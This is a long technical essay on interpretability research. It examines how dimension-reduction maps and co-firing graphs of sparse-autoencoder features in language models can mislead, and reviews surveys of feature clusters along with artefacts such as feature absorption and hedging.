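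UMAP, like t-SNE, works on neighbours. In both methods, neighbours in effect attract each other while all points repel each other. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, found that UMAP maps correspond to t-SNE maps with stronger attraction. More attraction shows gradual transitions better, while more repulsion shows separate clusters better and keeps more of the true neighbours. Whether a model's features appear as one continuous mass or as many separate clusters therefore depends partly on how the method balances attraction and repulsion.

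Force-directed drawing starts from a finished graph. A common program is ForceAtlas2, which Jacomy, Venturini and colleagues (2014), in *ForceAtlas2, a Continuous Graph Layout Algorithm for Handy Network Visualization*, describe as the default layout of the drawing software Gephi. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) gives its two forces:

attraction = d, only between units that share an edge

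repulsion = k(deg_i + 1)(deg_j + 1) / d, between all units

where *d* is the distance on the page, *deg* is a unit's number of edges and *k* is a constant. At the same distance, two units with 99 edges each repel each other 2,500 times as strongly as two units with one edge each. Hubs get a lot of room, including hubs that exist only because their units fire often.

| Method | Starts from | Tries to keep | What a reader cannot infer |
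|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | coordinates | the largest spread | that overlapping points are similar |
| t-SNE | distances | near neighbours | how far apart two clusters are |
| UMAP | distances | near neighbours | how far apart two clusters are |
| Force-directed | edges | closeness of joined units | anything about pairs without an edge |

### Why two dimensions are too few

According to a common form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, 8 ln(n) / ε² dimensions are enough to keep all distances among *n* points within a margin of error ε. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023), a critique of such maps in biology, cites 1,842 dimensions for 10,000 cells and an error of 20%. For the 16,384 Gemma features that Hussein and colleagues mapped, and an error of 10%, the formula gives about 7,760.

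The lemma's figure of 7,760 dimensions is more than the 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, so the lemma does not help reduce the number of dimensions for that model. It is also a worst-case guarantee that covers every possible set of points under a random projection. Particular sets can need far fewer dimensions, and points that lie on a plane need only two. Gemma's features therefore don't need 7,760 dimensions, although Chari and Pachter present their figure as a minimum.

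If all 16,384 features were equally far apart, a two-dimensional map would still have to place the farthest pair at least 127 times as far apart as the nearest pair. Discs centred on the points, each as wide as the smallest distance between any two points, would not overlap, so they would need a region at least 128 discs wide. The centres of the farthest two discs would therefore be at least 127 disc widths apart. A third dimension reduces the minimum ratio to about 24.

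The example is fairly realistic, although real features are not all equally far apart. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If two directions have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos θ. An unrelated pair is therefore about 1.41 apart, compared with about 1.26 for a clearly related pair with a cosine of 0.2.

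The theoretical limits are less severe for maps that only need to preserve neighbours. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, studied maps that place all neighbours within a fixed distance of each other and all other points farther apart. They proved that for nearly all graphs, the number of dimensions must grow at least with the logarithm of the number of points. Their general bound covers both curved and flat spaces. For 16,384 points it is two dimensions, so it does not rule out a two-dimensional map. For flat space they cite a much stricter result from 1989, which shows that nearly all graphs with *n* points need at least *n*/15 dimensions, or 1,093 here. But nearly all graphs are dense, with about half of all possible edges. If each point has only a few neighbours, a number of dimensions proportional to log *n* is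 enough, though this is still likely to be more than two.

### How t-SNE hides the strength of a cluster

Adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance doesn't change the t-SNE map. In the formula for p(j|i), the factor exp(−C / 2σ_i²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The main results in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) rely on this property.

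A t-SNE map can show the same two islands, with the same white space between them, for two data sets whose clusters differ greatly in relative separation. In the first, points are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters. Moving each point √500 along its own extra dimension produces the second. This adds 1,000 to every squared distance, so the distances become 31.64 within a cluster and 31.76 between clusters. The silhouette score, which compares the two distances and is at most 1, falls from 0.67 to 0.004.

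Bergam and colleagues made such an "impostor" for a real data set of 2,638 blood cells, and the impostor's map is nearly indistinguishable from the original's. They also found that changing the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by 1% or less produced strikingly different maps. UMAP was similarly unstable on these points.

These adversarial constructions show what a map could hide, but not how often this happens. In the impostor data, every point also keeps its nearest neighbours in the same order, so the islands reflect a real but tiny difference. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the constant may even help by filtering out noise that affects all distances equally. For related features with a cosine of 0.2, an island may therefore be a fair sign of similarity, but its sharp edge is not evidence that the features form an isolated group.

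Clusters can also disappear from a t-SNE map. This happened when Bergam and colleagues added one point at the centre of 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. The new point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, so it took over the shares of similarity that t-SNE assigns to each point's neighbours. On 2,225 BBC news articles, it took 220 such points to halve the map's silhouette score. t-SNE also tends to place distant outliers among the other points. In a sample of 5,050 card users, including 50 fraudsters, it mixed the fraudsters in with everyone else, while PCA kept most of them apart. A t-SNE map of a model's features could hide a rare, unusual feature in the same way.

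### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists have argued about these maps for longer than interpretability researchers have. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the reduction to two dimensions. The average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard similarity) was consistently above 0.7; at 0.7, two lists of 30 share about 14 neighbours. They also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, and by their measures the elephant represented the data about as faithfully as t-SNE and UMAP did.

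Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion. Both of Chari and Pachter's measures for the elephant concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. Lause and colleagues measured how often a cell's type could be predicted from its neighbours on the map. Accuracy was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62% for the elephant and PCA. No method kept as many as 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours, but the wrong neighbours mostly came from close by and had the same type.

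One objection to this defence is that the cell types came from clustering. Lause and colleagues answered it with simulated cells whose true classes they knew, and got the same result. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) also proved, in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data.

On balance, Lause and colleagues are right that these maps represent the data better than an arbitrary layout in the shape of an elephant. Both sides agree that the maps distort distances, and both advise against quantitative analysis of the two-dimensional positions. Chari and Pachter consider the maps counter-productive for exploration, while Lause and colleagues endorse exploring with them if someone then tests the resulting ideas in the original data. The case for the maps is weaker for language models than for cells, because nobody has a list of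 true feature types to check the clusters against. A neighbourhood on a feature map is a reasonable place to look for related features, but the gaps between clusters are less reliable. De Bodt and colleagues note that in maps of human genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. A feature that responds to both law and programming could similarly appear inside the law cluster.

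The arrangement of the islands depends heavily on where the points start. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, mapped 7,000 points sampled from a slightly noisy circle. From random starting positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangle with several tears. Both produced a circle when the starting positions came from a simpler method that had already recovered it. For three large sets of cells, they also correlated the cells' positions in maps of random subsamples with their positions in the full map. For t-SNE, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.98 when the starting positions came from PCA and 0.06 to 0.33 when they were random.

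### The visibility threshold

Graph drawings also have a visibility threshold that sets which edges appear. It can differ from the edge threshold used in the statistics, and people often adjust it by eye until the picture is readable.

Suppose that nine units, A to I, respond to text that changes gradually from court rulings through business news to sport. The associations between neighbouring units, in order, are 0.53, 0.51, 0.49, 0.54, 0.52, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.53, and all other pairs are below 0.40. The units form a line with small irregularities and no groups.

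| Cut-off | Edges left | What the drawing shows | Modularity of ABC, DEF, GHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 8 | one chain | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 6 | three islands: ABC, DEF, GHI | 0.67 |
| 0.525 | 3 | three pairs and three loose units | 0.67 |

A threshold of 0.50 removes the edge between C and D, whose association is 0.49, but keeps the edge between B and C, whose association is 0.51. If the program then computes the layout from the six remaining edges, nothing attracts C to D. Repulsion pushes the disconnected groups apart until it balances the weak pull towards the centre that drawing programs add to keep loose pieces on the page. The gap would be just as wide if C and D had an association of zero.

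A community algorithm run on the same six edges will return the same three groups, because the cut-off produced both the islands and the communities. If the researcher colours the islands by community, the colours will match perfectly, but the match is not independent evidence for the groups.

Some of this agreement would remain without a cut-off. *Grounding force-directed network layouts with latent space models* (2021) describes Andreas Noack's result that, under certain conditions, a force-directed layout solves a relaxed version of modularity maximisation, in which units can be placed anywhere instead of being assigned to groups. *A unified approach to mapping and clustering of bibliometric networks* (2010) points out that the link is less direct for some well-known layouts, whose formulas are only related to modularity. Still, a force-directed picture is poor confirmation of communities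 found by Louvain or Leiden. Chari and Pachter make the same complaint about standard software for cell data, which uses one neighbour graph for both clustering and layout.

Some researchers deliberately make groups stand out more in a layout. *fauci-email* (2021), a paper presenting a data set of a US health official's emails, first finds the communities, then adds random edges inside them before computing the layout. It warns that this can make groups look stronger than the real edges justify, and often shows the layout without the added edges alongside.

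It is safer to compute the layout from all the weighted edges before hiding the weak ones. In an interactive graph, viewers can easily check this by moving the threshold slider, which should leave the units in place.

### Feature maps in use

Most current maps of SAE features, including the Gemma map by Hussein and colleagues, do not show co-firing. The Gemma map, from Google's PAIR group, has cluster names written by a language model, but no measure of distortion and no second run for comparison. Its finding that many of the features concern programming still holds, because a count of features does not depend on where UMAP puts the points.

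*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, describes its UMAP maps of feature directions as exploratory. But it also proposes comparing the maps of models trained on different data. Two UMAP runs can differ just because they start from different positions, so the comparison needs several runs per model.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, which is another step removed from the model. A language model writes a short description of each of 36,864 features in the small model SmolLM2, a second model turns the descriptions into vectors, and a layered version of UMAP places those vectors on the map. Features end up close together if their descriptions are similar, whether or not they ever fire together. The labelling can also affect the map. The instructions to the describing model marked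 the relevant words with double angle brackets, and one reported cluster contains "placeholder markers" made of the same brackets, so some of that cluster probably comes from the instructions.

Mapper graphs are an alternative to maps that place every point. *Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues) builds them from word vectors. It computes one number per vector, such as its length, and cuts the range of that number into overlapping intervals. It then clusters the vectors within each interval. Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge joins any two nodes that share a vector. The overlap between intervals therefore determines which edges are possible, and without overlap there would be none. The tool usefully tests its explanations of the nodes by rewording the text, but this does not test the graph itself.

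A simpler variant, the ball mapper, covers the points with balls of a fixed radius and joins balls that share points. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows it beside a UMAP map of Gemma features. The comparison exposed at least one clear error, in which UMAP separated two features about music albums that are nearest neighbours in the original space. For the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters and the ball mapper showed several smaller ones, which the researchers interpreted as more varied specialisation. However, their program by default shrinks the balls until none holds more than five features. Smaller balls overlap less, so this setting could have produced some of the extra clusters.

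### Checks a reader can ask for

The most useful check is to measure the supposed group in the original space. For feature directions, this means comparing cosines within the group with cosines to features outside it. For a co-firing graph, it means comparing the associations, including those below the cut-off. Li, Michaud and colleagues tested their "lobes" this way as well as drawing them. In the nine-unit example, the check only requires comparing 0.49 with 0.51.

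Researchers can also report what share of each unit's ten nearest neighbours stay among its ten nearest on the map. With 16,384 features, random placement would keep 0.06% of them. A map that keeps 20% does far better than chance but still loses eight in ten neighbours. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (2024) describes a way to find doubtful placements.

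Rerunning the layout with new random seeds shows which arrangements are accidental, but only if the seed affects the starting positions. A map that always starts from PCA will look stable because its starting positions never change, so leaving out a random tenth of the features on each run is a better test. For a graph, the cut-off should also be varied, with the layout and communities recomputed at each value, and any islands that appear at 0.50 but not at 0.45 need an explanation.

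Finally, researchers can map a null graph using the same cut-off, layout and colours. In the earlier example of 1,000 units firing at random, a cut-off of 45 joint firings would leave about 65 of the roughly 500,000 possible edges. Software that hides units without edges would draw a few dozen small, tidy groups.

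## What surveys of real models have found

A tidy graph from a trained model is evidence of organisation only if the same procedure gives a different result when that organisation is absent. Four surveys have looked for groups of learned features at very different scales. Balcells and colleagues followed features from layer to layer in GPT-2. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for small clusters within a layer. Li, Michaud and colleagues divided a whole layer into a few "lobes". Deng and Jin make the boldest claim. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, they conclude that the network of features in a layer parallels the brain's cortex.

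| Study | Model and units | Text | Cut-offs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 24,576 SAE features in each of 12 layers | 10 million tokens of the Pile | firing at 20% of maximum, similarities below 0.1 set to zero | no null graph |
| Clarke and colleagues | GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, SAE features of one layer at a time | samples of the SAEs' training text | firing above 1.5 (GPT-2), edges cut until no cluster exceeds 200 features | independent firing |
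| Li, Michaud and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, about 16,000 SAE features in layer 12 | 50,000 documents from the Pile | firing above 1, all edges kept | shuffled labels, random directions |
| Deng and Jin | Gemma 3 270M and 1B, 16,384 transcoder features per layer | 1 million tokens of FineWeb-Edu | not stated in the abstract | not stated in the abstract |

The Pile is a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages.

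### Chains of features across layers

Many of the communities in GPT-2 are chains with one feature per layer. For example, a feature for words such as "panic" appears in each of the first six layers, and each version correlates at 0.96 to 0.99 with its counterpart in the next layer. This is probably because the SAEs of neighbouring layers each learned the same unchanged direction in the residual stream. The edges in such a chain are real, but they show storage rather than computation. Balcells and colleagues also interpret the chains this way, and suggest that SAEs could be more efficient without the duplicates.

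A feature is counted as passed on if it correlates at 0.95 or more with some feature in the next layer. By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and 80% do in the later layers. The 0.95 cut-off comes from a small experiment in which a person used short labels to judge whether the features in random pairs meant the same thing, and adjusted the cut-off accordingly. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote the labels, and some are wrong. For example, a feature for the words "pad" and "pads" is labelled as being about cushioning. Better labels could therefore change the cut-off and the share of features that count as new.

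Other groups look like logic gates. A feature for Estonia almost never fires unless two features in the layer before it also fire, one for the Baltic region and one mainly for Estonian place names. Necessity is at least 0.999 for both, and Balcells and colleagues interpret this as an approximate AND gate. But an AND gate also has to fire whenever both of its inputs are active, and necessity does not measure that. If the two earlier features fired together on 1,000 tokens, and the Estonia feature fired on 100 of those and on no others, necessity would be 1 for both even though the Estonia feature did not fire on the other 900.

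Without a null graph, the communities are hard to assess, but the directions of their features provide an outside check because the community algorithm had no information about them. In the communities that Balcells and colleagues show as examples, features in the same layer have directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional stream would typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so at least these examples are not random groupings. Others are less convincing, such as a community of 24 features that covers both the names "Allen" and "Adams".

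The researchers also repeated the count with 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and the correlations changed by 0.00019 on average. This is weak evidence that the graph's edges are stable, because most of the 6 billion correlations are close to zero in either sample, and the few strong pairs that become edges hardly affect the average. For one pair of layers, 86% of feature pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 10 million tokens.

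Their most direct evidence about mechanism comes from ablation. For each similarity measure, they sampled pairs of features across its full range, set the earlier feature to zero, and recorded the change in the later one. The average effect rose with similarity for all four measures, but the relationship was weak, and weakest for Jaccard, the measure Clarke and colleagues used to form their clusters. Zeroing one feature at a time can miss real causes, though, when two earlier features would each be enough to activate the later one.

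### Small clusters within a layer

Clarke and colleagues compared how often pairs of features fire on the same token with how often they would if they fired independently. Most features were roughly independent. A small fraction formed clusters whose members fired together more often than chance, and many pairs fired together less often.

They repeated this with seven SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, the smallest with 768 features and the largest with 49,152. Joint firing fell steadily as the dictionaries grew. Much of that fall would occur even if features fired independently. If 30 features are active on every token, two independent features from the smallest dictionary fire together on about 1,500 tokens in a million, and two from the largest on fewer than one. More informatively, pairs that fired together more often than chance would predict also became rarer, and the clusters became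 smaller.

The existence of the clusters is weak evidence of internal organisation, because Clarke and colleagues raised the edge threshold until the largest cluster had no more than 200 features. A random graph would also break into single nodes and small clusters under this rule, since a giant cluster forms only when nodes average more than about one edge each. The contents of the clusters are therefore better evidence. In Gemma, the rule at first gave an extremely high threshold because the marker that opens each text activated many features at once, so the researchers excluded such markers from the counts.

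One cluster in GPT-2's first layer has eight features. Seven each respond to a different day of the week. The eighth, a hub with edges to the others, responds to days written without a space in front, so "Monday" at the start of a line activates both the Monday feature and the hub. On its own, the hub looks like a second feature for Tuesday. Its role becomes clear only from the cluster, which is a good argument for looking at co-firing.

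But the cluster cannot show how GPT-2 processes dates. The first-layer SAE takes its input from the residual stream before any attention head or neuron has added to it, so the cluster describes the vectors the model uses to represent tokens. Training shaped those vectors, and the days do form a ring in the right order, but no circuit connects them. The cluster also depends entirely on the hub. A token cannot be both Monday and Tuesday, so the seven day features hardly ever fire together, and without the hub they would be separate nodes.

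A cluster can also lack features that belong in it, for the same reason. A similar group for the months lacks May, although the SAE has a feature for that month. A cluster of number words in Gemma runs from "two" to "ten" but lacks "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the model's activations, to detect number words from one to ten. A feature for "one" matched the probe's direction better than features inside the cluster did, but it didn't fire along with them. A missing edge is therefore poor evidence that two features are unrelated.

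Clusters from later layers seem closer to something the model computes. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, four features fire on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One is active in all such phrases, and the others respond to "one of" a stated number, "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" features are both active, the phrase tends to fall in between, such as "many of" or "almost all of", and is closer in meaning to the phrase whose feature is stronger. In GPT-2, a cluster for "how" has different features for asking a question ("how did you meet?") and for expressing degree ("how difficult this is"). Both are active when the meaning is unclear, which Clarke and colleagues interpret as possible uncertainty in the model.

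They are cautious about attributing these patterns to the model. A small SAE may have room for a "red" feature and a "circle" feature but not for "red circle", so both must fire to represent a red circle. A larger SAE could have a "red circle" feature, and the edge would vanish without any change in the model. Of a cluster that tracks positions in web addresses, they write that it "may not reflect composition in the underlying LM at all". The amounts cluster supports their caution, because an SAE for the same layer with about 22 active features per token, instead of 80, separated the phrases more cleanly. They expect clusters caused by ambiguous words to be more persistent, since a pun needs both meanings at once, but they have not tested this.

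The researchers also searched for their examples by hand. In Gemma, they looked through clusters of five to seven features for ones they could interpret, and they report that Gemma's clusters are generally harder to interpret than GPT-2's. The examples show that meaningful clusters exist, but not how common they are.

### Lobes and the directions of features

Li, Michaud and colleagues counted joint firing at a much coarser scale, over blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks from each document. They then split the features into a chosen number of lobes using spectral clustering, which divides a weighted graph where its connections are weakest. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

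This procedure makes no use of the features' directions, so the researchers could test whether each lobe also occupies its own region of activation space. Their null hypothesis was that features that fire together are spread evenly through the space. They tested it in two ways:

- They clustered the features a second time, by the cosine similarity of their directions, and measured how well the two groupings matched. The measure was adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for identical groupings. For the null, they shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters.
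- They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the fifth of the features that it had not seen. For the null, they replaced the real directions with random ones.

The real results were 954 standard deviations above the null in the first test and 74 in the second. Li, Michaud and colleagues conclude that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke", and they are clearly right, at least in ruling out chance.

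A match can be 954 standard deviations above chance and still be weak. Suppose both groupings split 16,384 features into equal halves. Shuffling the labels then gives a mutual information with a standard deviation of about √2 / (2 × 16,384), or 0.00004. Multiplied by 954, this is 0.041, which corresponds to an adjusted score of about 0.06. Two groupings that agree on 64% of the features would reach that score, compared with 50% agreement by chance. With more lobes, the same number of standard deviations would mean a closer match. The number of standard deviations, like the z-scores of single edges, grows with the amount of data as well as with the strength of the effect.

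The test also doesn't show why the two groupings match. Word2vec, a much simpler method that learns one vector per word from the words around it, also puts related words close together, and it has no layers in which functional modules could form. A model that had only learned which words occur together might also pass the test. Firing rates could also explain the match. If frequent features tend to have different directions from rare ones, and also tend to share a lobe, the two groupings will match for that reason alone. Shuffling labels only among features with similar firing rates would test this.

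One result in the paper's appendix suggests that the model contributes to the structure. Features with similar directions have higher phi coefficients in both layer 0 and layer 12, but the link is weaker in layer 0. Word statistics are the same for both layers, so the difference must come at least partly from the model's processing between them or from differences between the two SAEs. Li, Michaud and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms.

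They also do not explain why phi did best among their five measures of co-occurrence. It probably did best because the blocks are so long. Their SAE has about 41 active features per token. If firings were spread evenly, a feature with an average firing rate would fire at least once in 47% of the blocks. Jaccard similarity does not correct for firing rates, so two such features would score about 0.31 even if they fired independently. The Dice coefficient equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, so it ranks pairs in the same order and has the same problem. The overlap coefficient divides the joint count by the smaller of the two totals, so a feature that fires in 47% of blocks would score 0.47 by chance with every rarer feature. The simple matching coefficient gives pairs of rare features high scores because both are inactive in most blocks. Phi is zero for features that fire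 independently, whatever their firing rates, so it is the least likely of the five to sort features by how often they fire.

"Best" here means that the phi-based lobes agreed most closely with the features' directions, not that phi is best at finding features that work together. Still, the lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five measures, so at least that lobe does not depend on which measure is used.

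### Whole layers compared with the cortex

Deng and Jin built one co-firing network per layer from the features of skip transcoders in the Gemma Scope 2 release of McDougall and colleagues. A skip transcoder has an extra linear path from input to output, so its features only need to capture what that path misses. They tested each network for four properties of cortical networks: a small-world shape, communities, "scale-free" hubs, and a dissociation between structure and function. They report all four in both models, at "quantitatively similar values". Each property needs its own null model, but their abstract gives neither the null models nor the values.

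The usual small-world score is

σ = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand)

where C is the clustering coefficient, L is the average path length, and "rand" marks the same quantities in comparable random graphs. A score above 1 conventionally counts as small-world. By this formula, the correlation graph that Hlinka and colleagues built from a randomly connected system would score about 2.1. A score above 1 would therefore be unremarkable for a co-firing graph. It would have to beat a null that reproduces the effects of the counting as well as the density of the graph. The same applies to communities, since sparse random graphs can have high modularity.

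In a scale-free network, the number of nodes with *k* edges falls as a fixed power of *k*, so a few nodes have very many edges. Features differ greatly in how often they fire, and a suitable null model would keep those rates. Some of the features that fire most often may be little more than copies of single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that in transcoders for Gemma 3 1B, features matching one neuron make up only 2% to 4% of the dictionary but 27% to 48% of the features active at a given time.

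The dissociation between structure and function is the strangest of the four properties to find in a single layer. In the cortex, correlations of activity (function) only partly match the physical wiring (structure). Li, Han and colleagues apply the distinction to attention heads, which are connected through the weights from one layer to the next. Features within one layer have no such connections, so "structure" must mean something else here, such as the similarity of their directions. A mismatch would also appear if the co-firing edges were noise, because random edges match no structure. Unlike small-world shape and communities, dissociation doesn't require the co-firing graph to have any pattern, only to differ from another graph. It therefore counts as evidence of organisation only if the co-firing graph has already passed other tests.

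Deng and Jin also measured the networks' structure at different scales. In one method, they covered the network with boxes of a given width and counted the boxes needed. At scales smaller than a community, the count was proportional to the width to the power of −1.35, so doubling the width would leave about 39% of the boxes, compared with 50% for a simple chain and 25% for a flat grid. But in a network with short paths, a community is likely to be only a few steps across, so there are few widths from which to estimate the exponent. Deng and Jin also found that links between layers go through three phases with depth, which they call directed, broadcast and focused.

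Finally, they report that hubs and communities have interpretable meanings, ranging from pieces of words through syntax and semantics to word forms. This is encouraging, but features that fire on the same text will tend to have related meanings whatever produced the edges between them. Highly active features can also have little effect on the model's output. When Deng and colleagues applied their own co-firing method to transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, they could switch off essentially all of the most active features on some prompts without changing the output. They suspect that the missing information was in the transcoders' error, the part of the MLP's output that the features do not reproduce.

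### Does a brain-like graph mean functional organisation?

The best argument for Deng and Jin's conclusion is convergence. Evolution shaped the cortex and next-token prediction shaped the model, and these are very different kinds of optimisation. If both lead to clustered networks with hubs and communities, such networks may be a generally good way to process information, and the model's communities may have real functions, as brain regions do. Two models of different sizes gave similar results, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

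However, the two models come from the same family, and Deng and Jin analysed both with the same text, number of features and tools. The similarity between the graphs could come from the method as easily as from the models. The cortex is also just one of many systems with this kind of clustering and similar path lengths. When Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz introduced small-world networks in 1998, their examples were film actors, a power grid and the nervous system of a worm.

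Researchers disagree about whether these statistics explain function even in brains. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome*, a study of 831 healthy young adults, concludes that general intelligence depends on a small-world architecture. But Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, describes newer research in which broad measures of the whole brain network did not predict cognitive ability, while the connection patterns of particular regions did. Finding small-worldness in a language model therefore proves little about function there, since it is a doubtful guide to function even in brains.

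*A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous workshop paper without experiments of its own, makes a better argument for borrowing from neuroscience. It proposes that interpretability researchers adopt the field's methods without relying on any resemblance between models and brains. Before computing any statistic, they would state what the nodes and edges are, which prompts they used, which null model applies, and which behaviour the graph should predict. Otherwise, according to the paper, claims about the graph "mainly report preprocessing choices". The paper also specifies what would count as failure. For example, a small-world claim fails if σ is no higher than in the null model and the hubs predict nothing beyond what measurements of single units already predict.

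*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to meeting this standard. It uses graphs of neurons' activity to predict how well a model handles language, identifies hub neurons and "default networks", and reports that interventions on them affect performance on several benchmarks. This is the strongest evidence so far that position in such a graph matters. However, the hubs may matter because they are very active rather than because of their position. Removing equally active neurons that are not hubs would help to test this.

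The clearest test of the inference is to build the same graph for an untrained model. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this with OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers also released its random starting weights. Their nodes are the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model, linked each coordinate to the 20 others it correlated with most strongly, and used the Leiden algorithm to look for communities.

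The untrained model had communities too. Fernando and Guitchounts compared them with each layer's Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each coordinate before the layer alters each coordinate after it. In all 32 layers, the communities explained more of the variation in this table than random groups of the same sizes. The median z-score was 19.2, higher than in any of the trained models they tested. Even a large advantage over random groups therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything.

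The role of coordinates with edges to several communities did change with training. The researchers measured how strongly each layer amplifies a small change in such a coordinate, compared with a coordinate whose edges stay mostly inside one community. The difference was significant in none of the 32 layers before training, in 14 partway through and in 24 at the end. So in the trained model, a coordinate's place in the graph gives some information about how the model treats it. The effect is small, though, with a median difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation at the end of training. If the values follow bell curves, a coordinate with edges to several communities would be amplified more strongly in about 57% of random comparisons. The direction also varies between models. In Gemma 4 E4B, layers amplified these coordinates more strongly in 4 of 42 cases and less strongly in 13.

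## Whether the units themselves are artefacts

SAE features are not part of the model, unlike the residual stream coordinates that Fernando and Guitchounts used as nodes. An edge between two SAE features can be no more real than the features are.

Much of what researchers know about this problem comes from toy models. The researchers invent a set of features, decide which ones fire together, and add up the directions of the active ones to make artificial activations. Then they train an SAE on these activations and check whether it finds the original features.

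### How joint firing disappears

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used four features with directions at right angles to each other. When these fired independently, an SAE with room for four found them all. The researchers then made one feature (the child) fire only when another (the parent) did, as "dog" implies "animal". The parent was active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%.

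The SAE no longer found the two features separately. The cause is the sparsity penalty, which in this type of SAE is proportional to the sum of the activations:

1. If the SAE has one feature for "animal" and one for "dog", a dog activates both at strength 1, and the sum is 2.
2. If the "dog" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can produce the same vector alone, at a strength of √2, or 1.41.
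3. The "animal" feature must then be silent on dogs, or the SAE would add the animal direction twice. A negative weight for "dog" in its encoder cancels the positive weight for "animal".

Over all inputs, the average sum falls from 0.30 to 0.27 while the reconstruction stays perfect, so training favours this solution. In this solution, which researchers call absorption, the feature that looks like "animal" means "animal, except dogs".

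Absorption can remove the edge between two closely related concepts from a co-firing graph. In 10,000 tokens at these rates, the concepts "animal" and "dog" occur together 500 times, with a φ of 0.40. After absorption, their two SAE features never fire together, and φ is −0.11.

Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma Scope, Google's release of SAEs for Gemma 2. One feature fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fires instead and carries the first-letter information. Switching off the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of that feature's direction.

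They detected absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. This may partly explain why Clarke and colleagues found fewer co-firing pairs in larger dictionaries. Absorption would also produce pairs that fire together less often than chance, and Clarke and colleagues found many such pairs.

Absorption can be partial. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up post, describes parents that sometimes fire weakly instead of not firing at all, when the strengths of parent and child vary relative to each other. Whether the graph has an edge between parent and child then depends on the firing threshold. A parent that fires on dogs at only 10% of its maximum would count as active in a graph that accepts any activation above zero, but not under the 20% rule of Balcells and colleagues.

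The edges survive in GPT-2's days-of-the-week cluster. Matthew Clarke reported in a comment on *Broken Latents*, another post in the same series, that when the hub and a day feature fire together, each is about half as strong as the day feature alone. He also saw a possible pattern in which clusters whose features combine tend to have a hub, while clusters for ambiguous words are close to fully connected. But he gave a counterexample and wrote that he had not established how far a cluster's structure implies its function.

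### How false joint firing appears

An SAE with too few features can create false edges. In *Broken Latents*, an SAE with room for only five of 20 features learned two that were children of a parent feature it did not learn. Both took on part of the parent's direction and fired weakly when the parent was active without either child.

Suppose an SAE has features for "dog" and "cat" but none for "animal", so a horse would weakly activate both. If 10,000 tokens contain 500 dogs, 500 cats and 1,500 other animals, and no token is both a dog and a cat, the true φ for "dog" and "cat" is −0.05. If both features also fire on all 1,500 other animals, φ rises to 0.69, and two concepts that never occur together get one of the strongest edges in the graph.

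The false edge also depends on the firing threshold. If the "dog" feature contains a quarter as much of the animal direction as of the dog direction, a dog activates it at 1.25 and a horse at 0.25, exactly 20% of the maximum. A slightly higher threshold would remove the edge.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, traced this mixing to the reconstruction error. When an SAE has to leave out a feature, it can reduce this error by adding a little of the missing feature's direction to the features that correlate with it, or subtracting a little if the correlation is negative. Unlike absorption, which requires one feature to imply another, hedging therefore requires only a correlation.

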